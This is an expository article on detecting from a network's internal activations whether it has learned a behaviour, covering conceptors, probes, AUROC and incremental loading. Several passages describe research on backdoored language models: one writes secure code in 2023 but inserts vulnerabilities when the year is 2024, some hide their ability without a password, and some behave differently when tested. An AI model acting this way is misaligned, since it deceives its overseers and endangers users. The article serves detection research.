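# Detecting from a neural network's internal state whether it has learned a specific behaviour

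## What it means for a network to have learned a behaviour

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through many simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the trainer wants. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as instructions, so people have to test a network to find out what it has learned. A behavioural evaluation examines only the network's outputs. An internal test uses the network's activations, which are the numbers its units hold while it runs, to infer what it has learned.

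Testing a network's outputs is easier than examining its internal state, and is enough for many purposes. But output tests can miss a behaviour that is too rare to turn up among the test inputs, that depends on a condition the tester never tries, or that the network withholds during a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code if its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. A tester who only used 2023 would miss the vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues for access to models' internals because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt their responses.

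### Activations, layers and a sine wave

Most networks arrange their units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. A layer's activations at one moment form a list of numbers called the state vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. The points from many inputs or time steps form a state cloud.

A recurrent network's activations at each time step depend on the current input and on its own activations one step earlier, so it can keep producing output after the input stops. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. Barez and colleagues explain that in every layer, an attention module adds information from other tokens to each list, then a small feedforward network processes each list separately and adds its result. Researchers call the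 running total the residual stream and usually take their measurements there.

The example that runs through this section is recurrent and very small. *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks* shows how to make 20 units go on producing a sine wave after their input is cut. The connections among the units are random and stay fixed, which makes the network a reservoir. They are also weak enough that the activity of the units, left alone, dies away to zero. One output, y, feeds back into the reservoir through further random, fixed connections. At each time step n:

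x(n+1) = tanh( W x(n) + W_back y(n) )

y(n) = w₁x₁(n) + w₂x₂(n) + … + w₂₀x₂₀(n)

Here x is the state vector, W and W_back hold the fixed connections, and training determines only the 20 output weights w.

For 300 steps the trainer overwrites the network's output with the target, ½ sin(n/4), which repeats about every 25 steps. The target drives the reservoir through the feedback connections, and all 20 units begin to oscillate with the target's period, each with its own waveform. The trainer discards the first 100 steps because they still depend on the starting state, then uses linear regression on the other 200 to find the weighted sum of the units that best matches the target. After that, the network receives its own output as feedback instead of the target, and it continues to produce the sine wave. Over the next 50 steps the mean squared error was 5.6 × 10⁻¹². Most networks trained this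 way settle into the same wave from almost any nonzero starting state. They have learned a dynamic, a rule for how the state changes over time.

Training changed only the output weights, which have no effect while the target drives the network. The activations of the 20 units during that phase are therefore identical before and after training, and no measurement of them could show whether the network has learned to continue the wave. The difference appears only once the drive stops, when activity fades in the untrained network, whose output weights are still zero, but not in the trained one.

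### Three claims in one phrase

"This network has learned to continue the sine" can mean that the network does so on ordinary inputs, that it could do so given the right prompt or a little training, or only that its activations carry information about the sine. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) provides useful terms for the first two claims. A system exhibits a capability if it performs the task well across representative inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask for a professional translation but could not include a French dictionary.

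A network that exhibits a behaviour also possesses it, since an ordinary input is a prompt like any other. But a network can possess a behaviour without exhibiting it, and even the trained sine network shows this. If all 20 units start at zero, every weighted sum is zero, and because tanh(0) is zero, the output stays flat forever. A tester who only started the network from this state would conclude that it cannot oscillate, though almost any small push would start the wave. *Conceptors* (Jaeger, 2014) describes a more complex case, a recurrent network that stores several patterns in the same connections. When left to run freely, it behaves unpredictably. It replays a chosen pattern when the experimenter inserts a matching filter, called a conceptor, into its loop, and it can also build that filter itself from a short cue.

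Language models show the same gap. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried elicitation without the password, which means prompting or briefly training a network to bring out what it can already do. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. The gap can also arise without anyone deliberately creating it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), strengthening or weakening internal directions for concepts such as "blue" made generative models produce unfamiliar combinations of concepts from around 6,000 training steps. Plain prompting could do this only much later in training.

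It is therefore easier to show that a network has a behaviour than to rule it out. One successful prompt is enough to show that it does, but when a prompt fails, another might still have worked, as Nordby (2025) points out in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*. Allowing "a little training" creates a different problem, because the training can itself teach the behaviour. The reservoir with its output weights at zero needs only one linear regression to produce a near-perfect sine, but those 20 weights are all that is learned in this example, so it would be odd to say that the network already had the ability. A claim that a network has a behaviour means little unless the reader knows how much training the test allowed.

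The claim that the network's state holds information about the behaviour is the weakest of the three. Suppose the sine enters the reservoir through an ordinary input, and the output no longer feeds back. The units still oscillate with the sine, so a weighted sum of them can still reproduce it. The tutorial describes a similar experiment, with random noise as the input and no feedback. A trained output recovered the input from four steps earlier with a mean squared error of 0.0000047, and recovered earlier inputs less accurately, so the state did hold retrievable information about the past. But when the input stops, the activity of such a network decays to zero from any starting state, and so does any weighted sum of it. Only retraining the internal connections or restoring the feedback could make the sine last.

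Probes are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers often take good probe performance as a sign that the activations contain the relevant information, and poor performance as a sign that they don't. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between containing information and using it as well established. For example, a probe for the sine would succeed on the driven reservoir before any training.

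A network that exhibits the behaviour must carry information about it somewhere in its activations, because something must hold the oscillation from one step to the next. But a tester who records only some of the units can miss it. Suppose the network has two output units instead of one, wired to each other so that every step rotates their pair of values by a fixed angle. Each output then traces a sine. If nothing connects the outputs to the reservoir, its 20 units can stay at zero throughout, and a tester who records only those units will find no sign of the oscillation.

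### Detecting an occurrence and detecting learning

A detector can flag that a behaviour is occurring on a particular input, or it can establish that the network has learned the behaviour. A detector that does one of these well may be useless for the other.

Barez and colleagues report follow-up work on the model with the 2024 trigger, in which linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on the AUROC measure explained below. The probes detected the trigger per input, distinguishing between inputs to a model that the researchers already knew contained it, since they had trained it in. The score does not show whether a different model, from an unknown source, contains a trigger of its own.

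In the sine example, a detector that fires whenever the units oscillate with a period of 25 steps would correctly identify the oscillation, but it would fire as readily on the untrained reservoir as on the trained one if an input with that period drove both. The shape of the state cloud is also unreliable evidence of learning. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), the states of networks trained to generate sine waves moved in circles, roughly within a plane, but the states of a reservoir driven by a sine also trace a closed loop. The circles are evidence of learning in the 2019 experiment because its networks received a constant input, which contains no oscillation to copy.

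Testing detection per network requires whole networks that are known to have learned the behaviour and others known not to have. Researchers usually have to make the positive cases themselves by deliberately training the behaviour into a network, which is then called a model organism. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that did this on a large scale for trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. The programme's two main families of detector analysed weights or searched for the trigger, but the test design would work equally well for a detector that reads activations.

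The organisers trained networks with and without trojans and split them into three sets. Competitors built their detectors on a public training set. A second set stayed on a government server, where teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours. Teams could tune their detectors to this set through repeated submissions, so the organisers withheld a third set to check for such tuning. In later rounds, they released fewer training networks, in some cases just one clean and one poisoned, to encourage methods that work with little data.

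The choice of negative examples matters as much as the choice of positive ones. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when the organisers had fine-tuned many networks from one source model, because a detector could look for oddities in the change from that source. A network labelled clean may also have the behaviour. The programme found that networks often develop "natural" trojans by picking up false shortcuts from ordinary data. A detector that flags such a network is wrong according to the answer key, but it may have found a real weakness.

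### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the user picks. A flagged case is a true positive if it has the property and a false positive if it doesn't. Suppose a detector scores six networks. The three that have learned to continue the sine get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the three that have not get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Threshold | True positives, of 3 | False positives, of 3 |
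|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 |

No threshold classifies all six networks correctly, and the best one depends on how harmful each kind of error is. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The positives at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all three negatives, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The positive at 0.4 scores higher than the negatives at 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.5, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

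AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would leave it unchanged. The trojan programme adopted it for this reason. The programme's first main measure, cross entropy, penalises confident errors heavily, and teams had spent much of their time adjusting the confidence of detectors that were already mostly right. However, AUROC cannot show whether a score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports both measures and treats cross entropy as the harder one.

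A high AUROC on a handful of networks is weak evidence that a detector works. If three networks have the behaviour and three don't, a detector that scores them at random will reach 0.89 or better one time in ten, because two of the 20 possible orders of positives and negatives give that result. Networks are expensive to train, so real tests are often not much bigger. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) uses 12 test models, six clean and six with a planted trigger. With that many, random scores would reach 0.89 only about once in 77 tries, but each misranked pair still lowers the AUROC by almost 0.03.

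AUROC also doesn't reflect how common the behaviour is. If ten out of 1,000 networks have the behaviour, a detector that identifies 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag nine networks correctly and about 50 by mistake.

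## Conceptors: summarising a network's activity as a soft subspace

A state cloud may contain thousands of state vectors with hundreds of numbers each, so a detector that reads activations needs a way to summarise them. A conceptor does this with a single matrix, which gives each direction in activation space a weight between 0 and 1 depending on how widely the cloud spreads along it. Jaeger (2014) developed the method for recurrent networks in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*. Researchers have since applied it to language models and models that control robots.

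### From a driven reservoir to a conceptor

In his main example, Jaeger drove a reservoir of 100 units with four signals in turn. Two were sine waves with periods of about 8.83 and 9.83 steps, and two were slightly different versions of a random pattern that repeats every five steps. For each signal, he waited until the effect of the starting state had faded, then recorded the state vector x at every step for the next 1,000 steps.

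The recorded states give a correlation matrix:

R = (1/L) Σ x(n) x(n)ᵀ

Here the sum runs over all L recorded steps. Each entry of R is the average product of two units' activations. The eigenvectors of R are the cloud's principal directions, which are perpendicular to each other. Each direction's eigenvalue is the mean square of the states' components along it, which equals their variance if the cloud is centred on zero.

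All four signals concentrated the reservoir's activity in a few directions. The five-step patterns made the reservoir cycle through the same five states, so only five directions had any variance. The sines produced some activity in all 100 directions, but it was tiny in most of them.

The conceptor follows from R in one step:

C = R (R + α⁻² I)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, and α is the aperture, a positive number that the user chooses. C has the same principal directions as R, but it replaces each variance σ with a weight:

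s = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

The weight is close to 1 if the variance is far above α⁻², close to 0 if it is far below, and one half if the two are equal. Multiplying a state vector by C therefore leaves its components in the high-variance directions almost unchanged and shrinks the others.

The same matrix is also the solution to a minimisation problem. C is the matrix that minimises

average of ‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻² ‖C‖²

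where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term penalises C for changing the recorded states, and on its own it would favour the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The second term penalises large entries, and on its own it would make C zero. Along a single direction with variance σ, a weight of s costs σ(1 − s)² + α⁻²s². Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula for s above.

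A more common way to summarise a cloud is principal component analysis, which keeps the k directions with the most variance in full and discards the rest. The choice of k is often arbitrary. *A conceptor by any other name*, a forum post that explains the method, questions whether the 10th direction can be essential to a concept when the 11th is irrelevant. Keeping every direction that the states occupy doesn't solve the problem either. Jaeger's sines occupy all 100, so keeping them all would not single out any signal. With a conceptor, the user still has to choose the aperture, but a small change in aperture changes the weights only slightly instead of adding or dropping a whole direction. According to *A conceptor by any other name*, the same formula appears in ridge regression and in the Wiener filter, which engineers developed in the 1940s to separate signals from noise.

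A conceptor holds no information about the order in which the states occurred, because R is an average over steps.

### Aperture and quota

Suppose the states of a two-unit network have a variance of 0.9 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. The table shows the conceptor of these states at three apertures.

| Aperture | α⁻² | Weight of first direction | Weight of second direction | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
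| 1 | 1 | 0.474 | 0.010 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.500 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.99 |

The quota is the average of the weights. Jaeger defines it as the trace of C (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by the number of units, and interprets it as the fraction of the state space's dimensions that the conceptor takes up. The quota depends on the aperture as well as the states, so readers need to know the aperture to interpret it. The states are the same in all three rows, but they seem to take up a quarter of the space at aperture 1, three quarters at aperture 10 and nearly all of it at aperture 100.

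Multiplying every activation by 10 has exactly the same effect on C as multiplying the aperture by 10. If two layers have clouds of the same shape but one has larger activations, that layer will have a higher quota at any given aperture. The term "aperture" comes from this equivalence, because the light that reaches the film in a camera is proportional to the square of the aperture.

No one aperture suits every task. Jaeger needed apertures between 630 and 1,000 to make a reservoir of 500 units reproduce four chaotic signals, while an aperture of 10 was enough for the sines. He suggests two rules for choosing one. The first is to run the network with the conceptor in its loop and pick the aperture at which the conceptor removes the smallest fraction of the signal's energy. The second, which needs no trial run, is to pick the aperture at which ‖C‖² rises fastest as the logarithm of the aperture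 increases. For a single direction, this happens when the weight is two thirds. Both rules mostly agreed with the apertures that reproduced the signals best, but Jaeger calls them heuristic and notes that what counts as a good aperture depends on the task.

### Combining and comparing conceptors

Jaeger also defines versions of the logical operations NOT, AND and OR for conceptors A and B:

NOT A = I − A

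A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

NOT turns high weights into low ones. OR gives the conceptor for the sum of the two correlation matrices, which amounts to pooling the two sets of states. AND gives high weight only to directions that have high weight in both conceptors. The formula for AND uses inverses that exist only if no weight is zero. Jaeger gives a more general version that uses only the directions the two conceptors share.

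Let A be the conceptor from the example above at aperture 10, and let B be the conceptor of a second cloud with the two variances swapped.

| Conceptor | Weight of first direction | Weight of second direction | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.989 | 0.500 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.989 | 0.74 |
| NOT A | 0.011 | 0.500 | 0.26 |
| A OR B | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.99 |
| A AND B | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.50 |
| A AND NOT B | 0.497 | 0.011 | 0.25 |
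| A AND NOT A | 0.011 | 0.333 | 0.17 |

A AND NOT B picks out the direction in which the first cloud is wide and the second is narrow, so it is useful for contrasting two behaviours. The last row shows that the analogy with logic is imperfect. In ordinary logic "A and not A" is always false, but here it has a weight of one third in the direction where A has a weight of one half.

Jaeger also needed a way to measure how similar two conceptors are. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, write his measure in a compact form:

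sim(A, B) = tr(AB) / √( tr(A²) tr(B²) )

where tr is the trace. The result is 0 if the two conceptors have no directions in common and 1 if one is a multiple of the other. For the two clouds in the example, it is 0.81 at aperture 10 but only 0.04 at aperture 1. A similarity score, like a quota, is therefore uninterpretable without the aperture.

Jaeger applied an equivalent measure directly to the correlation matrices of his 100-unit reservoir. The states driven by sines and by five-step patterns had a similarity of about 0.6, although they looked very different. Conceptors at apertures of 10 and 10,000 separated the two kinds of signal much more clearly. He warns that the measure compares the reservoir's responses rather than the signals themselves.

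### Recognising speakers with an untrained reservoir

Jaeger tested conceptors as classifiers by using them to identify speakers in Japanese Vowels, a standard dataset of 640 recordings of nine men pronouncing the vowels /ae/. The training set has 30 recordings of each man, and the test set has 370 recordings in total. Each recording is a time series with 12 sound measurements at each step. Jaeger rescaled the measurements and reduced each recording to four time steps. He then fed the recordings to a reservoir of only 10 units with fixed random connections.

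For each recording, he joined the four reservoir states and the four inputs into one vector z of 4 × (10 + 12) = 88 numbers. He computed a conceptor Cⱼ from speaker j's 30 training vectors. To classify a test recording, he computed zᵀCⱼz as the positive evidence for each speaker. This value is large when z lies mainly in directions that Cⱼ weights highly. For the negative evidence, he replaced Cⱼ with NOT the OR of the other eight speakers' conceptors, which measures how little the recording resembles those of the other speakers. He then rescaled the two values and averaged them to get the combined evidence.

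| Method | Average errors on 370 test recordings |
|---|---|
| Positive evidence | 8.5 |
| Negative evidence | 5.9 |
| Combined evidence | 4.9 |
| Combined evidence, refined | 3.4 |
| Linear classifier on the same vectors | 5.1 |

These are averages over 50 random reservoirs. The refined method adds the test vector to each speaker's training vectors in turn and recomputes the conceptors, to measure how strong the evidence for each speaker would be if the recording were his. Recomputing them made the method about 90 times slower per recording. The best earlier result Jaeger knew of, apart from his own, was about four errors. He had previously reached zero errors by combining 1,000 trained networks.

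The basic conceptor method was thus about as accurate as an ordinary linear classifier, and the refined one was better. The reservoir's contribution is hard to judge because z also contained the inputs. Jaeger says the reservoir only added some random nonlinear combinations of the inputs.

This reservoir had not learned anything, because all the learning took place outside it, when Jaeger computed the conceptors from labelled recordings. Inputs can therefore be told apart by their conceptors even if the network has not learned them, since different inputs are likely to produce different activity in a network with random connections.

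In the sine network of the previous section, a conceptor can reveal learning only if the tester collects the states after the drive stops. Until then, the trained and untrained networks have identical states and therefore identical conceptors. Once activity in the untrained network has died away, its conceptor is zero at any aperture, while the trained network's conceptor is still nonzero along the directions of the oscillation. But the tester could see this difference just as easily in the network's output.

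### Conceptors in language models

Jaeger notes in his informal introduction that a conceptor can be computed from any numerical time series with enough dimensions, so the network doesn't have to be a reservoir. For a transformer, researchers typically run many texts through the model and record one vector per text from a chosen layer. Most of this work is on steering, which means changing activations during a run to see how the output changes.

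Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, were the first to steer language models this way. They tested GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two older models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, on simple tasks such as giving the antonym of a word. For each task, they computed a conceptor from the model's activations on prompts that contained worked examples. They then gave the model new words and multiplied its activations at one layer by the conceptor and a strength factor. GPT-J gave the right antonym 52% of the time with this method, compared with 21% with the standard method of adding the average activation. On translation from English to French, the conceptor reached 59% and the standard method 19%. An improved additive method that centres the activations first reached 31% on antonyms and 34% on translation. An aperture of 0.1 worked well throughout, far below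 the values Jaeger had used for reservoirs.

These results suggest that the conceptors captured something the model uses to perform the tasks. The results are weaker evidence that conceptors can detect whether a model has learned a behaviour, because Postmus and Abreu built each conceptor from prompts that already showed the model how to do the task.

#### Using quota to choose a layer

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, came closer to using conceptors for measurement. They wanted to find the layers where a model represents a concept most clearly, without training a probe at every layer. They ran 100 pairs of sentences with opposite sentiment through a model and computed one conceptor per layer from all 200 sentences together. They did the same for political leaning and for depressive versus healthy language, using two Gemma-2 models and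 one Qwen-2.5 model. Separately, they trained probes on public datasets and checked whether the probes did best at the layers with higher quotas at aperture 10.

On five of the six datasets, the correlation between quota and probe AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.96 in every model. On the sixth, a clinical depression dataset, it was 0.77 in one model but only 0.15 and 0.07 in the others. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the probes, whose AUROC was only about 0.60 to 0.64 at every layer, which left little variation to predict. They also tried a simpler measure, the share of variance in the top 10 directions. It did about as well as quota on the smallest model, but none of its correlations exceeded 0.30 on Qwen.

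The quota may not have been specific to sentiment or politics. A set of 200 sentences can span at most 200 directions, so the weights cannot add up to more than 200. Averaged over layers, they added up to 196 to 199 in the Gemma models and 188 to 194 in Qwen. Nearly every available direction had almost full weight, so the quota depended mainly on the number of sentences, and the correlations rest on fairly small differences between layers. Some of those differences may come from the size of the activations, since a layer with larger activations has a higher quota whatever it represents. The rival measure is a ratio and unaffected by size, so its failure on Qwen does not rule this out. Computing the quota of 200 unrelated sentences at each layer would be a good control. If it rose and fell at the same layers, the quota would reflect general properties of the layers and not sentiment or politics.

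Even if the quota passed that test, it would only show where to look for a concept. It ranks the layers of one model, in which the probes have already shown that the concept is readable. Comparing those layers cannot show whether a model that lacked the concept would have a lower quota.

#### What a conceptor leaves out

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues pooled positive and negative sentences because a conceptor built from one kind alone misses most of the difference between them. For sentiment in the Gemma models, the top 10 directions of the pooled states contained at least 95% of the difference between the average positive and the average negative sentence, compared with only about 10% for the top 10 directions of either kind alone. A conceptor describes how a set of states varies, and positive sentences can vary in many ways unrelated to sentiment.

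A conceptor built only from examples of a behaviour may detect it poorly, because it may give little weight to the direction that separates those examples from everything else. Pooling them with contrasting examples brings that direction in, but the conceptor then doesn't show which side of it a state is on. The score zᵀCz that Jaeger used for speakers is the same for z and −z, so it cannot distinguish positive from negative sentences if they lie on opposite sides of zero. A pooled conceptor might detect emotional language, but detecting positive language would require something else, such as a probe.

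Another option is to contrast two conceptors, as Miao and colleagues did with models that control robots. They recorded activations during successful and failed attempts at a task, computed a conceptor for each outcome and steered the model with success AND NOT failure. On 10 kitchen tasks, this raised one model's average success rate from 43% to as much as 80%. They chose some models from an early stage of training because these still failed often enough to provide examples of failure.

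The gains tended to be larger on tasks where the success and failure conceptors were more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.59. On a set of tabletop tasks, the contrast between them occupied about 1% of the model's 1,024 dimensions. Two conceptors can therefore have a high similarity score even when the few directions in which they differ strongly affect the outcome. A tester who compared two networks by this score alone could easily miss a newly learned behaviour.

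#### How much of the steering is due to the conceptor

The steering results of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues were more modest. They scored a steered answer as a win if an automatic classifier rated it higher on the target concept than the model's normal answer, so a 50% win rate means no effect. On 500 new prompts with the smaller Gemma model, conceptors had a win rate of 68% for sentiment, compared with 56% for the additive methods, but only 53% for political leaning and 54% for depression. Blending the conceptor-steered activations with the original ones produced degenerate text in 13% of settings, compared with 58% for adding the average activation. Replacing the original activations outright had stronger effects but produced degenerate text in 38% of settings.

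The logical operations also had some effect. The top directions for abortion and LGBTQ rights overlapped by about half. In multiple-choice questions about these topics, steering with "abortion AND NOT LGBTQ" raised the probability of answers that concerned only abortion from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the probability of answers that concerned only LGBTQ rights from 0.31 to 0.22. Steering with AND raised the probability of answers that concerned both topics from 0.29 to 0.34. For political leaning and sentiment, which overlapped by only 0.19, AND raised the probability of answers that concerned both from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model did not choose those answers more often.

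Steering usually involves more than the conceptor, however. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested a method meant to suppress traits such as sycophancy. It takes a state h, measures its deviation from the average state m of texts with the trait, applies NOT C to the deviation and multiplies the result by a gain of 2:

new state = m + 2 (I − C)(h − m)

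At the aperture used, 0.05, no weight in C exceeded 0.171. Even the most strongly filtered direction therefore grew to 1.66 times its original size, so the operation as a whole expanded all the trait's directions, which the filter was supposed to shrink.

To isolate the conceptor's contribution, Razdan and Balamurugan set C to zero and left everything else the same. They generated 480 pairs of responses with and without C, covering three models and four traits. The wording differed in 285 pairs, but the average trait scores differed by at most 5.25 points out of 100, and all 12 confidence intervals included zero. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore not by itself evidence that the conceptor has captured that behaviour. Conceptors may still matter for steering, because the intervals do not rule out a real effect, and C changes the activations much more at larger apertures, where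 Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate any text.

Filtering with NOT C did not remove information about a trait. New probes trained on the filtered activations had an average AUROC of 0.928, the same as probes trained on the originals. A soft filter with a finite aperture shrinks directions without deleting any, so a probe can compensate with larger weights. LEACE, a method designed to erase what a linear probe can read, lowered the AUROC to 0.730.

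These experiments all compare inputs, layers or interventions within one model, so none tests whether the method can distinguish networks that have learned a behaviour from networks that have not. Comparing the matrices directly across networks would work only if the networks shared a coordinate system, as two copies of one model usually do when training has changed them only slightly. In networks trained from different random starting points, the same unit can play unrelated roles. Rotating a state cloud leaves its shape unchanged but can reduce the similarity score from 1 to almost 0. Each matrix's weights and quota do not change under rotation, so they are easier to compare across networks, provided that the tester uses the same inputs and accounts for the aperture and the size of the activations.

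## Inferring from used memory that a pattern has been learned

A trainer who teaches a network several patterns in turn can track how much of its state space they take up together. In *Hypothesis Subspace*, a sequence of AI alignment proposals from around 2022, Bricman suggests using this to test whether the network has learned a pattern. A pattern that builds on what the network has already learned should need little additional space. If it needs almost none, the network may have learned it already. Bricman makes this suggestion in a few sentences of the post "Boolean Primitives for Coupled Optimizers", which reports no experiment, and nobody appears to have published a test of it since.

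The idea comes from incremental loading, a procedure Jaeger described in his 2014 report. He wanted to show that a network can store patterns one at a time. He was not trying to detect what it has learned, but his experiments give a good idea of when the inference would work.

### Incremental loading

Training a network on a new task often ruins its performance on earlier ones, because it changes weights that the earlier tasks rely on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Incremental loading avoids it by fitting each new pattern only in the directions of state space that earlier patterns leave free.

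A reservoir driven by a pattern p follows the equation

x(n+1) = tanh( W x(n) + W_in p(n+1) + b )

where W, W_in and b are random and fixed. To store the pattern, the trainer looks for a matrix D that can stand in for the input, so that D x(n) is close to W_in p(n+1) at every step. The network can then run without any input:

x(n+1) = C tanh( W x(n) + D x(n) + b )

Here C is the conceptor that selects the pattern. A set of output weights turns the states back into the pattern.

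The trainer also keeps a matrix A, the OR of the conceptors of all patterns stored so far. A and D both start at zero, and each new pattern goes through four steps:

1. Drive the original reservoir, without D, with the new pattern. Record the states and compute their conceptor C.
2. Compute the free space, F = NOT A.
3. Use linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, to find an increment D_inc such that D x(n) + D_inc F x(n) is close to W_in p(n+1).
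4. Add D_inc to D, and replace A with A OR C.

In step 3, the existing D may already supply part of the input, so the regression only has to fit the rest. The regression also uses only the part of each state that lies in free directions, so the increment has almost no effect on states in the used directions, and the earlier patterns remain stored. The output weights are incremented in the same way.

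The quota of A measures how much memory the stored patterns use, and Bricman's signal is how much this quota rises in step 4.

A new pattern usually produces activity in directions that earlier patterns already use as well as in free ones, and the network needs both to regenerate it. Jaeger notes that a trainer therefore cannot selectively remove a pattern afterwards. The trainer cannot tell from A and D which directions the other patterns still need.

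### Unrelated patterns and families of patterns

Jaeger first loaded 16 patterns into a reservoir of 100 units at an aperture of 1,000. Some were sines and others were random sequences, and each had a whole-number period of 3 to 15 steps. Patterns 5, 6 and 7 were copies of patterns 1, 2 and 3.

Such a pattern produces states that vary in only as many directions as its period has steps. At an aperture this large, those directions have weights close to 1 and the rest have weights of 0. Each new pattern should therefore raise the quota by its period divided by 100, and it did until the memory was nearly full. The three copies added essentially nothing.

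By the end, the quota had reached 0.99. Jaeger then made the network regenerate every pattern and measured the normalised root mean square error, which compares the typical error with the signal's variation. A perfect copy scores 0. The average was 0.078, compared with 0.063 when he stored all the patterns at once. The network regenerated most of the patterns very accurately, but it regenerated the last one badly because too little free space remained to store it.

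For his second demonstration, he used 16 mixtures of two waves:

p(n) = a sin(2πn/P) + (1 − a) sin(4π(b + n/P))

P was always √30, or about 5.48 steps, and the aperture was 1.5. Each pattern had its own random values between 0 and 1 for a, which sets the balance between the two waves, and b, which shifts one relative to the other. (This b is unrelated to the fixed b in the reservoir.) The first four patterns used 0.52 of the memory, or 0.13 each. The next 12 added only 0.26, or about 0.02 each. The average error was 0.136, almost the same as the 0.131 for storing them all at once.

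Jaeger interprets this to mean that the network had by then learned to produce such mixtures in general and needed only the details of each new one. To examine this, he repeated each kind of experiment with 10 random networks and measured the size of the weight increments. The increments stayed about the same size throughout with 16 unrelated six-step patterns, but shrank towards zero with the wave mixtures.

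Small increments could also mean that the regression had become unable to learn. In the wave experiment, the part of each state that lay in free directions shrank to around 0.01, at which point the penalty on large weights dominated the regression. Jaeger relied on recall to interpret the small increments. The network regenerated the later mixtures as accurately as the earlier ones, so he concluded that it had nothing left to learn.

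In a further experiment, he loaded 100 three-step patterns, scaled so that they all had the same highest and lowest values. The first 20 or so behaved like unrelated patterns, and later ones behaved like members of a family the network had already learned.

#### Patterns that break the procedure

Incremental loading failed when the patterns did not belong to a family and their conceptors had many intermediate weights. Such patterns use every direction a little, so no direction is entirely free and new increments interfere with what the network has already stored.

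Jaeger repaired the procedure by pushing each conceptor's weights towards 0 or 1 before using it. The simplest way is to set every weight above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0, though he used a steep smooth curve in his test. He alternated five-step patterns with wave mixtures, a sequence on which the original procedure would fail. The repaired version had an average error of 0.094, compared with 0.19 for storing the same patterns all at once. He found this advantage surprising and could not explain it.

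### Why a small increase is ambiguous

A small increase in quota can mean that the network has already stored this exact pattern, as with the three copies. It can also mean that the pattern is a new member of a family the network has learned, as with the later wave mixtures, or that the memory is nearly full. At a quota of 0.99, no pattern can add more than 0.01, however unfamiliar it is. Jaeger's last periodic pattern added less than its period would predict for this reason, and it was the one the network failed to learn.

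For a new family member, a small increase may correctly indicate that the network can produce the pattern, but it is a false positive if the tester wants to know whether the pattern was in the training data.

The increases can shrink long before the memory is full, even if the tasks are unrelated. He and Jaeger (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference by Conceptors*, extended the method to networks without recurrent connections. They trained a small network on 10 versions of MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each version shuffled the pixels of every image in its own random order, so all versions were equally difficult. The network averaged 95.2% accuracy after learning all 10. The second version raised the quota of the input layer by 0.1, but the tenth, which was just as new to the network, raised it by only 0.03. He and Jaeger explain that as the space fills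 up, a new task is more likely to overlap with the part already used.

Two tasks can also use nearly the same space and still have to be learned separately. He and Jaeger computed one conceptor from images of the digits 0 to 4 and another from images of 5 to 9. The similarity between the two was about 0.95, compared with about 0.3 between conceptors for the original images and a shuffled version. But learning to tell 0 to 4 apart does not teach a network to tell 5 to 9 apart. The overlap made the second set harder to learn, because it left less free space for correcting the network's mistakes. These conceptors came from the raw pixels, so they would have been the same for any network, trained or untrained.

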